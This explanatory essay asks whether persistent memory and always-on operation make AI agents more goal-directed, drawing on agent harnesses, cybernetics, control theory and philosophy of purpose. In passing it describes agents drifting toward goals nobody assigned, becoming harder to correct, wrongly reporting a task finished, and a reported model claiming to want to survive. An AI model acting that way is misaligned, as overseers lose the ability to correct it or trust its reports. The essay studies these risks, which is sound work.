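# Does giving AI models persistent memory and continuous operation make them more goal-directed?

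## What an agent with memory is, and what "more goal-directed" could mean

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act, for instance by running commands, sending email or placing orders. Developers now leave agents running for days or months and give them memory that lasts across conversations. People who study AI safety disagree about whether this makes agents more goal-directed. The answer matters to them because a system that keeps pursuing a goal for months, despite interruptions, could be much harder to correct than one that answers a question and stops.

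The question is hard partly because an agent's goal can be stored in several places at once, most of them outside the model. It therefore helps to describe an agent one part at a time.

### From a single call to a running agent

An agent is built from individual calls to a model. In each call, software sends the model a text (the prompt) and the model returns a continuation. The call doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the model keeps nothing from it for the next call. This makes the model stateless, meaning that its output depends only on its weights, the prompt and some randomness in how words are sampled.

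A chatbot can refer back to what a user wrote ten minutes ago because the software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes how the user sees one message go in and one come out, while the model receives the new message plus the entire history.

An agent also needs software that calls the model repeatedly, known as the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the software calls the model, the model produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message with no tool request and control returns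 to the user. The harness is all the software around the model, including the loop, the tools, any memory and any automatic messages. OpenAI's servers allow a request to refer back to an earlier response, but Codex resends everything instead, mainly to keep each request stateless and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data. So even when an agent works for six hours, it does so through a series of separate model calls, each starting only from text.

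The text cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In March 2026 Waites put this limit at 200,000 tokens for most models and perhaps a million for the largest, with an academic paper taking up about 10,000. When a long job exceeds the limit, the harness usually replaces the history with something shorter, which is called compaction. A crude method keeps only the last few exchanges, but more often a model writes a summary. In Waites's version, a second program tracks the token count and, past a threshold, pauses the agent, has another model call summarise its context, replaces the context with the summary and lets the agent resume. Codex also compacts automatically, and the shortened history it gets back includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the original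 conversation, so a person cannot read everything that carries over.

Nothing in this process indicates to the model that it has happened. Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered a compaction, and then asked the agent whether it had experienced one. It answered no. When asked where the summary in its context had come from, it confidently and wrongly said that the system had supplied a briefing at the start of the conversation. Adding one line with the number of compactions so far corrected the answer. This matters for goals because, if a summary omits part of an instruction, the model has no sign that anything is missing unless the harness provides one.

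Persistent memory is information stored outside the model that survives the end of a session, which is one continuous transcript of messages and tool results. It comes in several kinds, and the AI Village, a public project in which more than 15 agents work on shared goals every weekday, uses most of them. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that each prompt there contains basic information about the agent's situation, then a memory text the agent has written, then recent events. After every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to note down whatever it will need. The note goes at the end of the memory text, and a new session begins. When the memory text gets too long, the agent has to shorten it. The agent can also use retrieval, which is a search of stored records on demand. It asks a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the transcript from that period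 and answers.

Agents still lose information from their memories. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. An agent may recover lost information from other agents or from its own files on GitHub, a site for storing code, so its surroundings also serve as a kind of memory. The goal is less likely to be lost, because the harness repeats it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every call. The organisers usually set a new goal each Monday with a message in the group chat, and the agents' memories carry over from one goal to the next.

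An agent also needs a way to start working without a person. One way is to schedule sessions. OpenAI's *Automations*, a page of its Codex documentation, distinguishes tasks that start afresh each time from "heartbeat-style" ones that return to the same conversation and keep its context. For heartbeat-style tasks, OpenAI advises writing a durable prompt that covers what to do on each run, what is worth reporting and when to stop. The other way is the re-prompt, an automatic message that the harness sends to restart an agent when it stops. Codex has a goal mode that works like this. A person writes a goal, which OpenAI's *Prompting* describes as "both the starting prompt and the completion criteria." *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a separate component that stores the goal, schedules the next turn and checks the budget each time. OpenAI states that Codex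 can then work for many hours and stops when it is confident that it has met the stopping condition.

*Codex CLI /goal* (2026), from the same practitioner's site, describes a bug report in which the harness could fail to restore the continuation prompt after compacting in the middle of a turn. This fault in a few lines of ordinary software might well cause an agent to wander off its task.

### A bakery's agent over three sessions

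Suppose a baker tells an agent to keep at least 40 bags of flour in the storeroom. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives a similar example for software engineers, an agent that reorders a manufacturer's parts when one falls below its safety stock. This agent may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods to arrive. In the meantime, its process may restart, or a supplier's message may arrive late, twice or never.

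On Monday the baker types the instruction, and at first the goal exists only in that message in the context window. The model asks for a stock count, and the harness returns 31. The model then asks for quotes, picks a mill and orders 60 bags for Friday. Before its final message, it records the order in a memory file. The baker saves the instruction in the harness as standing text for every later session. Monday would have gone the same way without persistent memory, because the context window held everything the model needed.

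On Wednesday a timer starts a second session with an empty context window. The harness fills it with the standing instruction, the memory file and a note that the timer went off. The count is now 24, but 60 bags are on the way, so the model correctly orders nothing. Without the memory file, the model would still have the goal from the standing instruction but no record of the order, so it would compare 24 with 40 and buy another 60 bags. With the memory file but not the standing instruction, it would read that somebody ordered flour but have no minimum to check the count against. Without either, it would have only the note about the timer. An agent can lose its aim and its record of progress separately, and the two losses look quite different to an observer.

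Two weeks later the stock is at 35 and the agent reorders. The mill raises the price after taking the order, and a long e-mail exchange follows. The agent can argue its case better because its memory file records the price it paid last time. During the exchange, the baker writes that the minimum should be 50 until the holidays are over. The context window then fills up, and the harness compacts it into a summary that covers the price dispute but omits the baker's remark. The standing instruction still sets the minimum at 40, so the agent may now work towards an outdated goal. Waites's remedy for this kind of loss is pinning, in which the agent or the user marks a text and compaction restores it word for word.

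Then the model outputs a message saying it is waiting for the mill to reply, and the loop ends with the shelves still short. If the harness has a re-prompt, it automatically sends a message that the goal is unmet and the agent should continue, and the model writes to a second mill. Such instructions and re-prompts put an agent under completion pressure. Someone who saw only the e-mails would probably call the agent determined, but could not tell how much of that determination came from the model and how much from the re-prompt.

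### Always-on agents in late 2026

Commercial products now work this way. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT with their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). "Always-on" describes the user's experience more than how the agent runs. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building always-on agents* (2026), such an agent has no model call running most of the time. When an event arrives, a session starts, the agent loop runs, the agent saves information about what happened, and everything stops until the next event.

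Anthropic surrounds the loop with an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Without the inbox, events would call the agent directly, so two that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Anthropic attributes the recent return of these agents to models that better judge what a user intends and when to check in, and to falling prices, which have helped long tasks most. Its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical work.

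OpenAI has also worked on a mode that leaves more to the model. WIRED reported on August 27, 2026 that the company was developing a persistent mode for Codex, and its instructions appeared in Codex's public code that month. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a blog post based on that code, describes how the model is to look for useful follow-up work if the harness calls it again without a new request from the user. Before each pause, the model records the goal, the recent status, the criteria for completion and the time of the next check. Checks come every one to three minutes while work is active and less often when progress slows. The instructions also state that "Persistence does not broaden that scope", and the agent must stop and ask before changing anything outside its authorisation. In early September OpenAI had not enabled the mode on its servers, and a spokesperson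 said there were no plans to release it soon.

The post sorts background agents by who decides when they run and who decides what they work on. For an ordinary scheduled task, a person decides both. In goal mode, the agent sets its own pace and a person decides what counts as finished. In persistent mode, the model decides both when to run and what to work on, within limits a person has set. Follow-up work that an agent finds for itself is closer to a self-chosen goal than anything in the bakery example so far, although the agent looks for that work because it was instructed to.

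### Three questions in one

"More goal-directed" can refer to the strength of an agent's pursuit, to its stability or to the origin of the goal.

The strength of an agent's goal-directedness is how hard it tries, or the degree to which it uses the abilities it has to bring about a particular outcome. Researchers have proposed formal measures of this. When the mill does not answer, for example, a more strongly goal-directed agent might write to other mills instead of reporting the silence and stopping. Results alone are a poor guide to strength. The Wednesday agent that lost its memory file and bought 60 bags too many tried just as hard as the one that bought none, but it lacked a fact. Much of what memory adds to an agent's performance may likewise come from better information, with no change in effort.

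Goal stability is the degree to which the agent keeps pursuing the same outcome over time and under disturbance. The baker's agent has a stable goal if it is still aiming for 40 bags of flour after six months and any number of compactions. If its behaviour has moved away from what the baker asked for, that is goal drift.

Origin concerns goals that nobody assigned. Suppose that after some friendly e-mails the agent writes in its memory file that it should stay on good terms with the mill. Every later session reads that line, and by spring the agent is turning down cheaper flour from other suppliers. The baker never asked it to protect the relationship, but doing so could still serve the assigned goal, since a friendly supplier is more likely to deliver on time. The baker could test this by cancelling the flour instruction and seeing whether the agent still tries to stay on good terms with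 the mill. Even if it does, a sceptic could reply that the model is only following a sentence in a file, as it would follow any other.

The three answers can differ for the same agent. An agent that counts the bags each morning and sends a single e-mail when they run short, every day for a year, pursues its goal stably but rather weakly. Another might pursue its goal strongly but not stably, trying twenty mills in one day and working on sugar three weeks later because most of its notes happen to be about sugar. A third could keep the flour above 40 without fail while also cultivating a friendship with the mill. Memory might increase one of the three qualities and reduce another, so a yes or no to the overall question would leave out most of what there is to learn.

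It also has to be clear whether the goal belongs to the model or to the whole system. A short script with a timer, a stock count and the number 40 in it would also keep the bakery stocked with flour, and whether such a script has a purpose is an old question in the theory of feedback. Adding a harness could make the whole system more goal-directed without changing the model inside it.

There are four competing views on whether memory and continuous operation make a model more goal-directed. On the cybernetic view, a system is purposive if it keeps measuring how far things are from a goal state and acts to close the gap, so the loop and the memory supply what a bare model lacks. Others hold that memory lets an agent form its own goals and keep them between sessions. A more deflationary view is that training and instructions supply the goals, and memory and the loop only carry them forward.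 Finally, some expect long operation to weaken goals, because the first instruction becomes a smaller and smaller part of a growing context that the harness keeps summarising.

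## The view that feedback and memory make a system purposive

The cybernetic view, the oldest of the four, grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

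Self-regulating machines have existed since antiquity. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, starts with a water clock from the third century BC and goes on to the governor that James Watt invented for steam engines in 1788. In the governor, two metal balls spin on a shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and work a valve that lets in less steam, so the engine slows. If it slows too much, the balls drop and the valve lets in more. People had also seen purpose in such machines before 1943. American philosophers and psychologists had compared purposeful animals with machines like thermostats, as Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of these ideas. The 1943 essay built the comparison into a general classification of behaviour, with the engineers' idea of feedback at its centre.

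### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues look only at what goes into an object and what comes out, not at how it works inside. They define behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone behaves only passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They say that not all machines are purposeful. A clock, for example, is orderly but doesn't move towards any final condition, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target does.

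The next division, and the important one, is whether purposeful behaviour uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal continually modify what the object does so as to reduce the gap between its present state and the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues call only behaviour with this feedback "teleological". They divide it again by whether the object predicts. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating its path, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes higher-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

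Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but their own table includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their example is a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake's eyes to guide. Nahas suggests that they use "feedback" in two senses, for the signal from the goal that has to start any purposeful act and for the further signals that keep steering teleological behaviour.

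A language model that answers one question and stops is roughly like the snake. The question directs the answer, but the model gets no information about how the answer turned out. In an agent loop, the same model gets the result of each command before it chooses the next. The 1943 classification would put this whole system in a different class, even though the model's weights are the same. This is the simplest form of the cybernetic argument that continuous operation makes AI systems more goal-directed.

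Memory plays almost no part in Rosenblueth and colleagues' argument that feedback makes a system purposive. They mention it once, to say that a robot built to behave like an animal would have only a rudimentary memory. A simple thermostat corrects its errors without keeping a record of past temperatures. The argument for memory came from later work on control.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow recognised that feedback can also make a machine miss its target. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and turns too far. It then gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more in the other direction, and misses the light after a series of growing swings. They compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient is steady at rest, but when he tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand shakes more and more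 widely as it gets close, and the water spills. Nahas reports that Wiener and Bigelow had noticed the problem in machines and asked Rosenblueth whether anything like it occurred in people, and that he immediately recognised it as a condition called purpose tremor.

### Ashby's machine that rewires itself

A thermostat always reacts to cold in the same way, so it can't control the temperature if somebody wires the heater backwards. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could cope with this sort of change, and in 1947 he built the Homeostat. Asaro describes it in *An historical essay on cybernetics* as four connected units that settled into a pattern of currents and together resisted outside disturbances.

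The homeostat had two levels of feedback. At the lower level, each unit counteracted the currents from the others, much as a thermostat counteracts cold. At the higher level, if a unit's variable went outside its limits, a stepping switch changed the unit's connections to an arbitrary new setting, and kept changing them until the variables stayed within their limits again. Ashby called this ultrastability and offered it as a model of how animals adapt. The switch then stayed where it was, so the machine kept the setting that had worked. This is a very crude memory, because it stores one way of responding but no record of how the machine found it.

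An agent that writes "the mill ignores e-mails, phone instead" in its notes does something similar, because it has changed how it responds and kept the change that worked. But the Homeostat could search only for ways to keep its variables within limits. Ashby had set those limits, and the machine's stepping never changed them. In Ashby's account, an adaptive machine gets better at keeping its variables within limits that it does not set.

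### How to find out what a system is controlling

William Powers, an American control theorist, thought psychologists had misread engineers' diagrams of control systems. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) points out that the arrow labelled "input" in these diagrams is the reference value, the state the machine should maintain and against which it compares what it senses. Psychologists took it for a stimulus. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because a person will set it, for example by turning a dial. Nobody outside an animal can set its reference value, and Powers says that another name for this internal reference is purpose.

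Powers therefore concluded that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. Its actions vary as needed to keep what it senses the same. Powers tested this idea, known as perceptual control theory, on people using a handle to control a bar on a screen. The bar's position was the sum of the handle's position and a random disturbance that the person could not see. A practised person asked to hold the bar level kept it within about 2% of the full scale, and the handle's movements were a near mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between handle and disturbance was usually above 0.99, while the correlation between handle and bar was usually below 0.1, even though the bar was the only thing the person could see.

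A researcher who looked for causes by correlation would dismiss the bar as irrelevant, so Powers proposed finding out what a system controls by disturbing something and seeing whether the system restores it. In one experiment, the screen showed four bars, each with its own hidden disturbance, and one handle moved all of them. Powers asked people to pick a bar and hold it steady. Handle movements alone did not reveal the choice, because they affected every bar. But three bars wandered, while one stayed far steadier than the disturbances and the handle would have left it by chance. When Powers covered the steady bar with cardboard, it began to wander too, but covering the others made no difference. The person was therefore controlling that bar by sight.

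People could also hold more abstract things constant, such as the difference in height between two bars or the straight line through three of them. Powers counted at least 16 possibilities in this display. Several would look like aimless drifting to an observer who watched only single bars.

The same test can be applied to the bakery agent and its 40 bags of flour. Somebody could take 20 bags away and see whether an order follows, or give the baker free flour. They could also hide the stock count from the agent, which would serve the same purpose as the cardboard strip. Powers gives a calculation for an animal that presses a lever for food. Suppose it keeps its intake at 6 pellets an hour and each pellet takes 10 presses. It will press 60 times an hour. If it gets 2 free pellets an hour, it should press 40 times, and with 6 free pellets it should stop, as animals do when food arrives freely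 at the rate they were maintaining. If free flour makes the bakery agent stop ordering, it was controlling the stock. If it goes on ordering, it was probably doing something else, such as placing an order every fortnight because its notes show one every fortnight.

Powers also gives a reason to be careful about inferring an agent's character from its behavior. In a good control system, the way actions vary with disturbances depends mostly on the surroundings. When a bird turns its head to follow a bug, its movement matches the bug's almost perfectly because of the geometry of looking, not because a precise mechanism in the bird converts one movement into the other. Any sufficiently strong controller in the bird's place would move in much the same way. Similarly, an agent may send a mill thirty e-mails only because dealing with that mill takes thirty e-mails.

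### What a stored number does to a control loop

A small calculation shows what memory can add. Imagine a storeroom with a machine that can heat or cool it. The temperature is x, the reference value is r, and the error e is x − r. Each hour the machine changes the temperature by u, and sunlight adds a constant disturbance d of one degree:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d, with d = 1.

A machine with no memory might simply remove half the error it measures, so u = −0.5e. Each hour's error is then half the last one plus 1. Starting from zero, the error goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, where it stays because the machine is removing exactly the one degree that the sun puts in. The machine acts only when there is an error, so some error has to remain. If it removes g times the error instead, the room settles at 1/g degrees too warm, but above g = 2 the temperature swings more and more wildly. A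 machine of this type therefore cannot settle closer than half a degree from its target.

With memory added, the machine stores one number, z, the sum of all errors before the present one, and sets u = −0.5e − 0.1z. While the room is too warm, z and the cooling it produces grow until the error is zero. By then z has reached 10, and 0.1 × 10 supplies the one degree of cooling that cancels the sun's heating, so z in effect records how strong the sun is. If the sun's contribution rises to two degrees, z will climb to 20 and the error will return to zero, whereas without memory the room would settle 4 degrees too warm.

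Raising the weight on the stored sum from 0.1 to 0.6 makes the machine react so strongly to old errors that it keeps cooling long after the room has reached its target. It then heats for too long.

| Hours elapsed | Error, no memory | Error, weight 0.1 | Error, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 1.11 | −1.81 |
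| 8 | 1.99 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 2.18 |
| 14 | 2.00 | −0.06 | −2.62 |

If k is the weight, deviations from the settled state are multiplied each hour by the roots of λ² − 1.5λ + 0.5 + k = 0. Both weights here give complex roots, whose size is the square root of 0.5 + k. At k = 0.1 that is about 0.77, so deviations die away. At k = 0.6 it is about 1.05, so each swing is larger than the one before. Swings start to grow once k exceeds 0.5. The machine with the weight of 0.6 has the same memory and target as the good one, but it corrects too strongly for past errors.

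In the final case, the weight is 0.1 again, and someone turns the dial to 5 after the room has settled at 20 degrees. The machine cools the room, overshoots to about 1 degree because of the errors it added up on the way down, and then settles at 5. It holds 5 degrees against the sun as well as it held 20. The stored number ends at 10 in both cases because it depends on the sun and not on the target. Someone who read the machine's memory could work out how sunny it had been but not the target temperature.

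Memory made the machine's pursuit of the reference value more accurate, or wrecked that pursuit when badly set, but in neither case did it protect the value itself. A machine with a better memory more accurately pursues whatever value is on the dial, even one set by mistake. In the terms used for AI agents, memory can strengthen goal-directedness without making the goal more stable.

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s that some controllers need a memory like the stored sum. Their result, the internal model principle, applies to any controller that brings the error to zero against every disturbance of a certain kind, and still does so when the details of the system it controls change slightly. Such a controller must contain a model of the process that produces those disturbances. For a constant disturbance, the model can be a single value that stays the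 same until an error changes it, and z is such a value. If the sun's contribution grew by one degree every hour, a single sum would no longer be enough. The room would settle 10 degrees too warm, and the machine would need a second stored sum, a memory of the trend, to bring the error to zero.

The principle does not imply that every successful agent needs persistent memory. A machine with no memory and a permanent extra degree of cooling built in (u = −0.5e − 1) would work perfectly well as long as the sun stayed the same. A language model's weights contain much built-in knowledge of this sort, about how suppliers behave or which errors a program tends to throw. Memory becomes necessary when the agent has to deal with something its makers could not build in, like the price this particular mill charged in March. The controller has to model the disturbance, but the principle does not require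 a model of the goal.

### The agent as a control system, and where the fit is loose

Most of the parts have a counterpart in the bakery. The stock count is the measurement, the instruction to keep 40 bags is the reference value, and the bakers who use up the flour are the disturbance. The model compares the count with the instruction, and its orders are the control action. The agent loop and the timers close the circuit, because without them the model would make the comparison only once and the flour would run out. On this view, the purposive system is therefore the agent together with its harness, and perhaps more. Nahas quotes Ashby as insisting that the system to study was "the whole thing, organism and environment".

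The memory file in the bakery does a slightly different job from z, though, because it records flour that is on order but has not arrived. The agent that lost this record bought another 60 bags, correcting again when a correction was already on its way. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of overshoot. Such a record is valuable when delays are long, since an agent that got its flour within a minute could just count the bags.

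Delay and step size cause trouble even with good records. Powers worked out what happens when a control system acts in separate steps, as an agent does when it is inactive between checks. Loop gain measures how strongly an error comes back as a correction, and the people at the screen had a gain of at least 30. A controller that strong would swing more and more widely if it made its full correction at every step. By Powers's formula, it does best when it makes only about 3% of the correction at each step, and at about 6.5% it oscillates endlessly. A person at a handle moves smoothly without thinking, but somebody may have to build this restraint into an agent, for example by capping the size of an order or blocking reorders while a delivery is due.

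The analogy gets weaker when the goal is not a quantity. "Keep 40 bags" gives an error with a size and a direction, but with "Write a good report on the flour market" the model has to judge from the text how far along it is. It may wrongly report that it has finished. A thermostat can also be wrong if its sensor is faulty, but it cannot reason its way to a false conclusion. Many assigned goals also come to an end, whereas the storeroom machine would run for as long as it had power. The goal mode in OpenAI's Codex stops when the model is confident that it has met the condition, so whether control continues depends on the model's own assessment of the error.

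The largest difference is that a language model agent's inputs can change its reference value, whereas the temperature in the storeroom cannot turn the dial. The agent's instruction, measurements, notes and messages from suppliers all reach the model as text in the same context window, so an e-mail from the mill or a poor summary can change what the agent aims for. After the compaction that lost the baker's new minimum, the bakery agent would keep steering accurately towards the wrong number. Feedback theory gives no reason to expect a language model agent to hold its reference value steady, and experiments are needed to find out whether agents do so over long runs.

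It is also unclear whether such an agent is an artificial or a natural control system in Powers's sense. An artificial system has its reference set from outside, as with a dial, while a natural one sets its reference from within. The baker's standing instruction resembles a dial, but Powers's human subjects took instructions too. They held the bar level when the experimenter asked, though they could have held it anywhere, and when asked for "some other position" they chose one themselves. Powers remarks that an experimenter who sees the wrong result can only stop and persuade the subject to reset the inner reference. A prompt may be more like persuasion than like turning a dial, since the model interprets it and can in principle give it less weight than something it learned in training, though how much less is hard to say without experiments.

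This bears on why people worry about goal-directed AI, because a control system treats any push away from its reference as a disturbance and works against it. If the baker decides there is too much flour and carries ten bags out of the storeroom, the agent will order ten more, but it will stop if the baker edits the standing instruction. A strong loop is useful and fairly harmless as long as people can find and change its reference value. It is worrying when they can't, and memory adds to the worry if it both strengthens the loop and scatters the goal through hundreds of pages of notes.

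### Holy Grails and thermostats

Philosophers attacked the 1943 account soon after it became famous. Richard Taylor thought it was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observes that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also notes that Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a goal as a "correlation" with another object but never define the term. In the ordinary sense of the word, any two things in some mutual relationship would count as correlated.

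The view also seemed to exclude some purposeful behaviour. As Nahas retells the argument, a knight may spend a lifetime seeking the Holy Grail, but if the Grail doesn't exist, the knight can't become correlated with it or receive a signal from it. Even the torpedo, the favourite example of 1943, fits the view poorly, because its goal is the ship's destruction rather than the ship itself. Taylor himself thought that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps tacit, that the behaviour will help bring it about.

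In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They described a car following a man down a road with the clear purpose of running him over, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanical system were driving instead of a person. They evidently thought it would make none. According to Nahas, they also widened their classification so that a compass needle counted as passively purposeful, which is an odd reply to Taylor's complaint that the definition was too broad.

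The Grail example is much less of a problem if the reference value is inside the system. A knight can compare each cup with his idea of the Grail and keep searching, whether or not the Grail exists. Similarly, a language model agent can look for a bug that does not exist, because its instructions contain a description of the bug. Taylor's point therefore counts against defining goals purely by outward behaviour, but only weakly against feedback. In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt likewise thought that the critics' objections applied mainly to the assumption that the system can be treated as a black box.

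The objection that thermostats would count as purposive is harder to answer, and it is older than cybernetics. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry was writing about the purposes of thermostats and steam governors in 1917. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* sets a stricter condition, that an action is purposeful only if its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. A thermostat has no expectations, but an agent that writes "if I order from the second mill, the flour will be here by Friday" and then places the order at least seems to act on one, though a sceptic can say that this is only more text.

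Someone who holds the cybernetic view can also accept that a thermostat has a purpose, though a very limited one, since it can handle only one kind of disturbance with one kind of action. The question then becomes how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome and how many routes it can find to the same end. A language model in a loop far exceeds a thermostat on both counts, mostly because of the model's abilities. This seems the better reply for anyone interested in safety, because a person can ask whether an agent will be hard to stop without settling whether it has a purpose in the full human sense. However, this reply makes "the loop makes it purposive" a weak claim, since it is equally true of a toilet tank.

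The philosopher Hans Jonas would not have accepted that feedback and memory give a machine even a tiny purpose. Nahas discusses his example of a ship's pilot who is replaced by an automatic device. The device keeps the ship on course, but the course serves a person's purpose. Even a human pilot who merely follows orders is serving the commander's purpose. Jonas thought that purposes had to originate in a living thing, because a living thing must keep acting in order to go on existing. An organism dies if it stops metabolising, whereas an always-on agent has no model call running for most of the day, and its files would be unharmed if the next event came a month later. If Jonas is right, memory and continuous operation do not bring an agent any closer to having purposes of its own, though they may make it much better at carrying out somebody else's.

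Other philosophers explain a system's purpose by its history. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, argues that natural selection accounts for the structures and processes in organisms that are directed to ends. The biologist Ernst Mayr held, as Nahas explains, that organisms are goal-directed because of a genetic program that selection has shaped over many generations. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan later developed general theories along these lines. On these theories, the heart's function is to pump because pumping is the reason hearts still exist, and a damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function. A system has a goal if it has its present form because earlier versions brought about a certain result, so feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient.

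For a language model, the obvious history of selection is training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. A loop and a memory file that a developer adds later have no such history with the model, so on this view they could help it reach its goals but could not give it any. A standard objection is that if two agents were identical, but one was produced by training and the other by an accident in a computer's memory, they would write the same emails and resist the same interruptions, yet only the first would have goals. That result may be acceptable in biology, where the question is often why an organ exists, but it is not much use for predicting what an agent will do next.

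But the notes in an agent's memory can also go through a process of selection. Suppose that for months the bakery agent keeps the notes that seemed to help and deletes the rest, and every later session reads what remains. The remaining notes are then there because of their effects. If a line about staying on good terms with the mill survives a hundred rounds of pruning because orders went smoothly whenever the agent followed it, even a selection theorist might have to say that the line is there for a purpose the baker never chose.

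## The view that memory lets an agent form and keep goals of its own

If a baker's agent turns down cheap flour because of a line in its own notes, it is pursuing a goal the baker never gave it. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, expects such behavior as developers give agents memory. His *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) begins with why employers would pay for memory. People with dense anterograde amnesia keep their old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but someone would have to write down every exception in advance. A model without memory has much the same limitation. Memory also lets an agent reuse the results of a long computation, which avoids the expense and risk of error in repeating it.

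An agent will mostly store conclusions that affect how it acts. Many of these, such as which folder the reports go in, just help with goals it already has, but a few change what it in effect pursues. Herd imagines an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest to people. It concludes that some animals or AIs count as people, and saves that conclusion. In every later session, it applies the same values to a different set of beings. Herd compares this with a child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. Developers would like to block this kind of learning and keep the useful kind, but Herd thinks the two would be hard to separate neatly.

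The agent in this example still has the values it started with, and the new belief only changes whom they cover. It has not yet chosen a goal of its own, though that may make little difference to people who have to live with it. Herd's more speculative idea of "value crystallization" is closer to an agent choosing its own goals. A language model has many vague values, some of which conflict. If it reflects on them and stores its conclusions, later reflection will build on those conclusions, and the values might settle into a coherent set that further reflection doesn't change. Which set that is could depend heavily on what the agent happened to conclude first. Herd thinks the result could be good or bad and is very hard to predict.

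The kind of memory also matters. Herd is less worried about compaction and other ways of managing the context window. Retrieval resembles human memory for events, while fine-tuning resembles learning facts and skills. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so nobody could find a goal formed that way by reading a file. In the comments under Herd's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern concluded that ChatGPT's newly improved memory used retrieval and a written summary of the user, because people had found that the model either knew a fact from another session or didn't. Fine-tuning should have produced vague, partial recall. The agents in the AI Village also keep their memories as text. Lasting goals in agents like these would have to come from notes that a model writes and later rereads.

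When Herd wrote in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. He had little evidence, only reports that ChatGPT had claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and that models had drifted into radical statements in long talks with each other. He had not looked into these reports closely. He proposed putting an agent with a retrieval or fine-tuning memory into a text-based virtual world to see what beliefs it formed. The agent would not need to be competent at real work there. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) comes close to this. Its agents are on an island and keep one file for events and another for general knowledge.

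### What a plan file can and cannot do

An agent can believe that good relations with a mill are useful without intending to keep them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a commitment distinct from desires and beliefs. He thinks people need such commitments because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. His example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, which means he has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to see an old friend that afternoon. An intention normally controls what he does when the time comes, and until then it resists reconsideration, so he doesn't weigh up the whole trip again every hour.

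Because plans resist reconsideration, it can be reasonable to keep to one even when a full reconsideration would lead to a different choice. Suppose somebody has decided on the theatre and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. They might choose a concert if they thought it all through again, but doing so takes time and might upset other arrangements. Bratman adds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, which are reasonable if they work out well enough in the long run.

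A plan file can help an agent keep a goal across sessions. Each time the agent reads a line such as "renew the contract with the mill in May", it has to work out how to do that. The plan also tends to resist revision, because although the model could deliberate afresh in each session, it has little basis for reconsidering if the file records the decision without the reasons for it.

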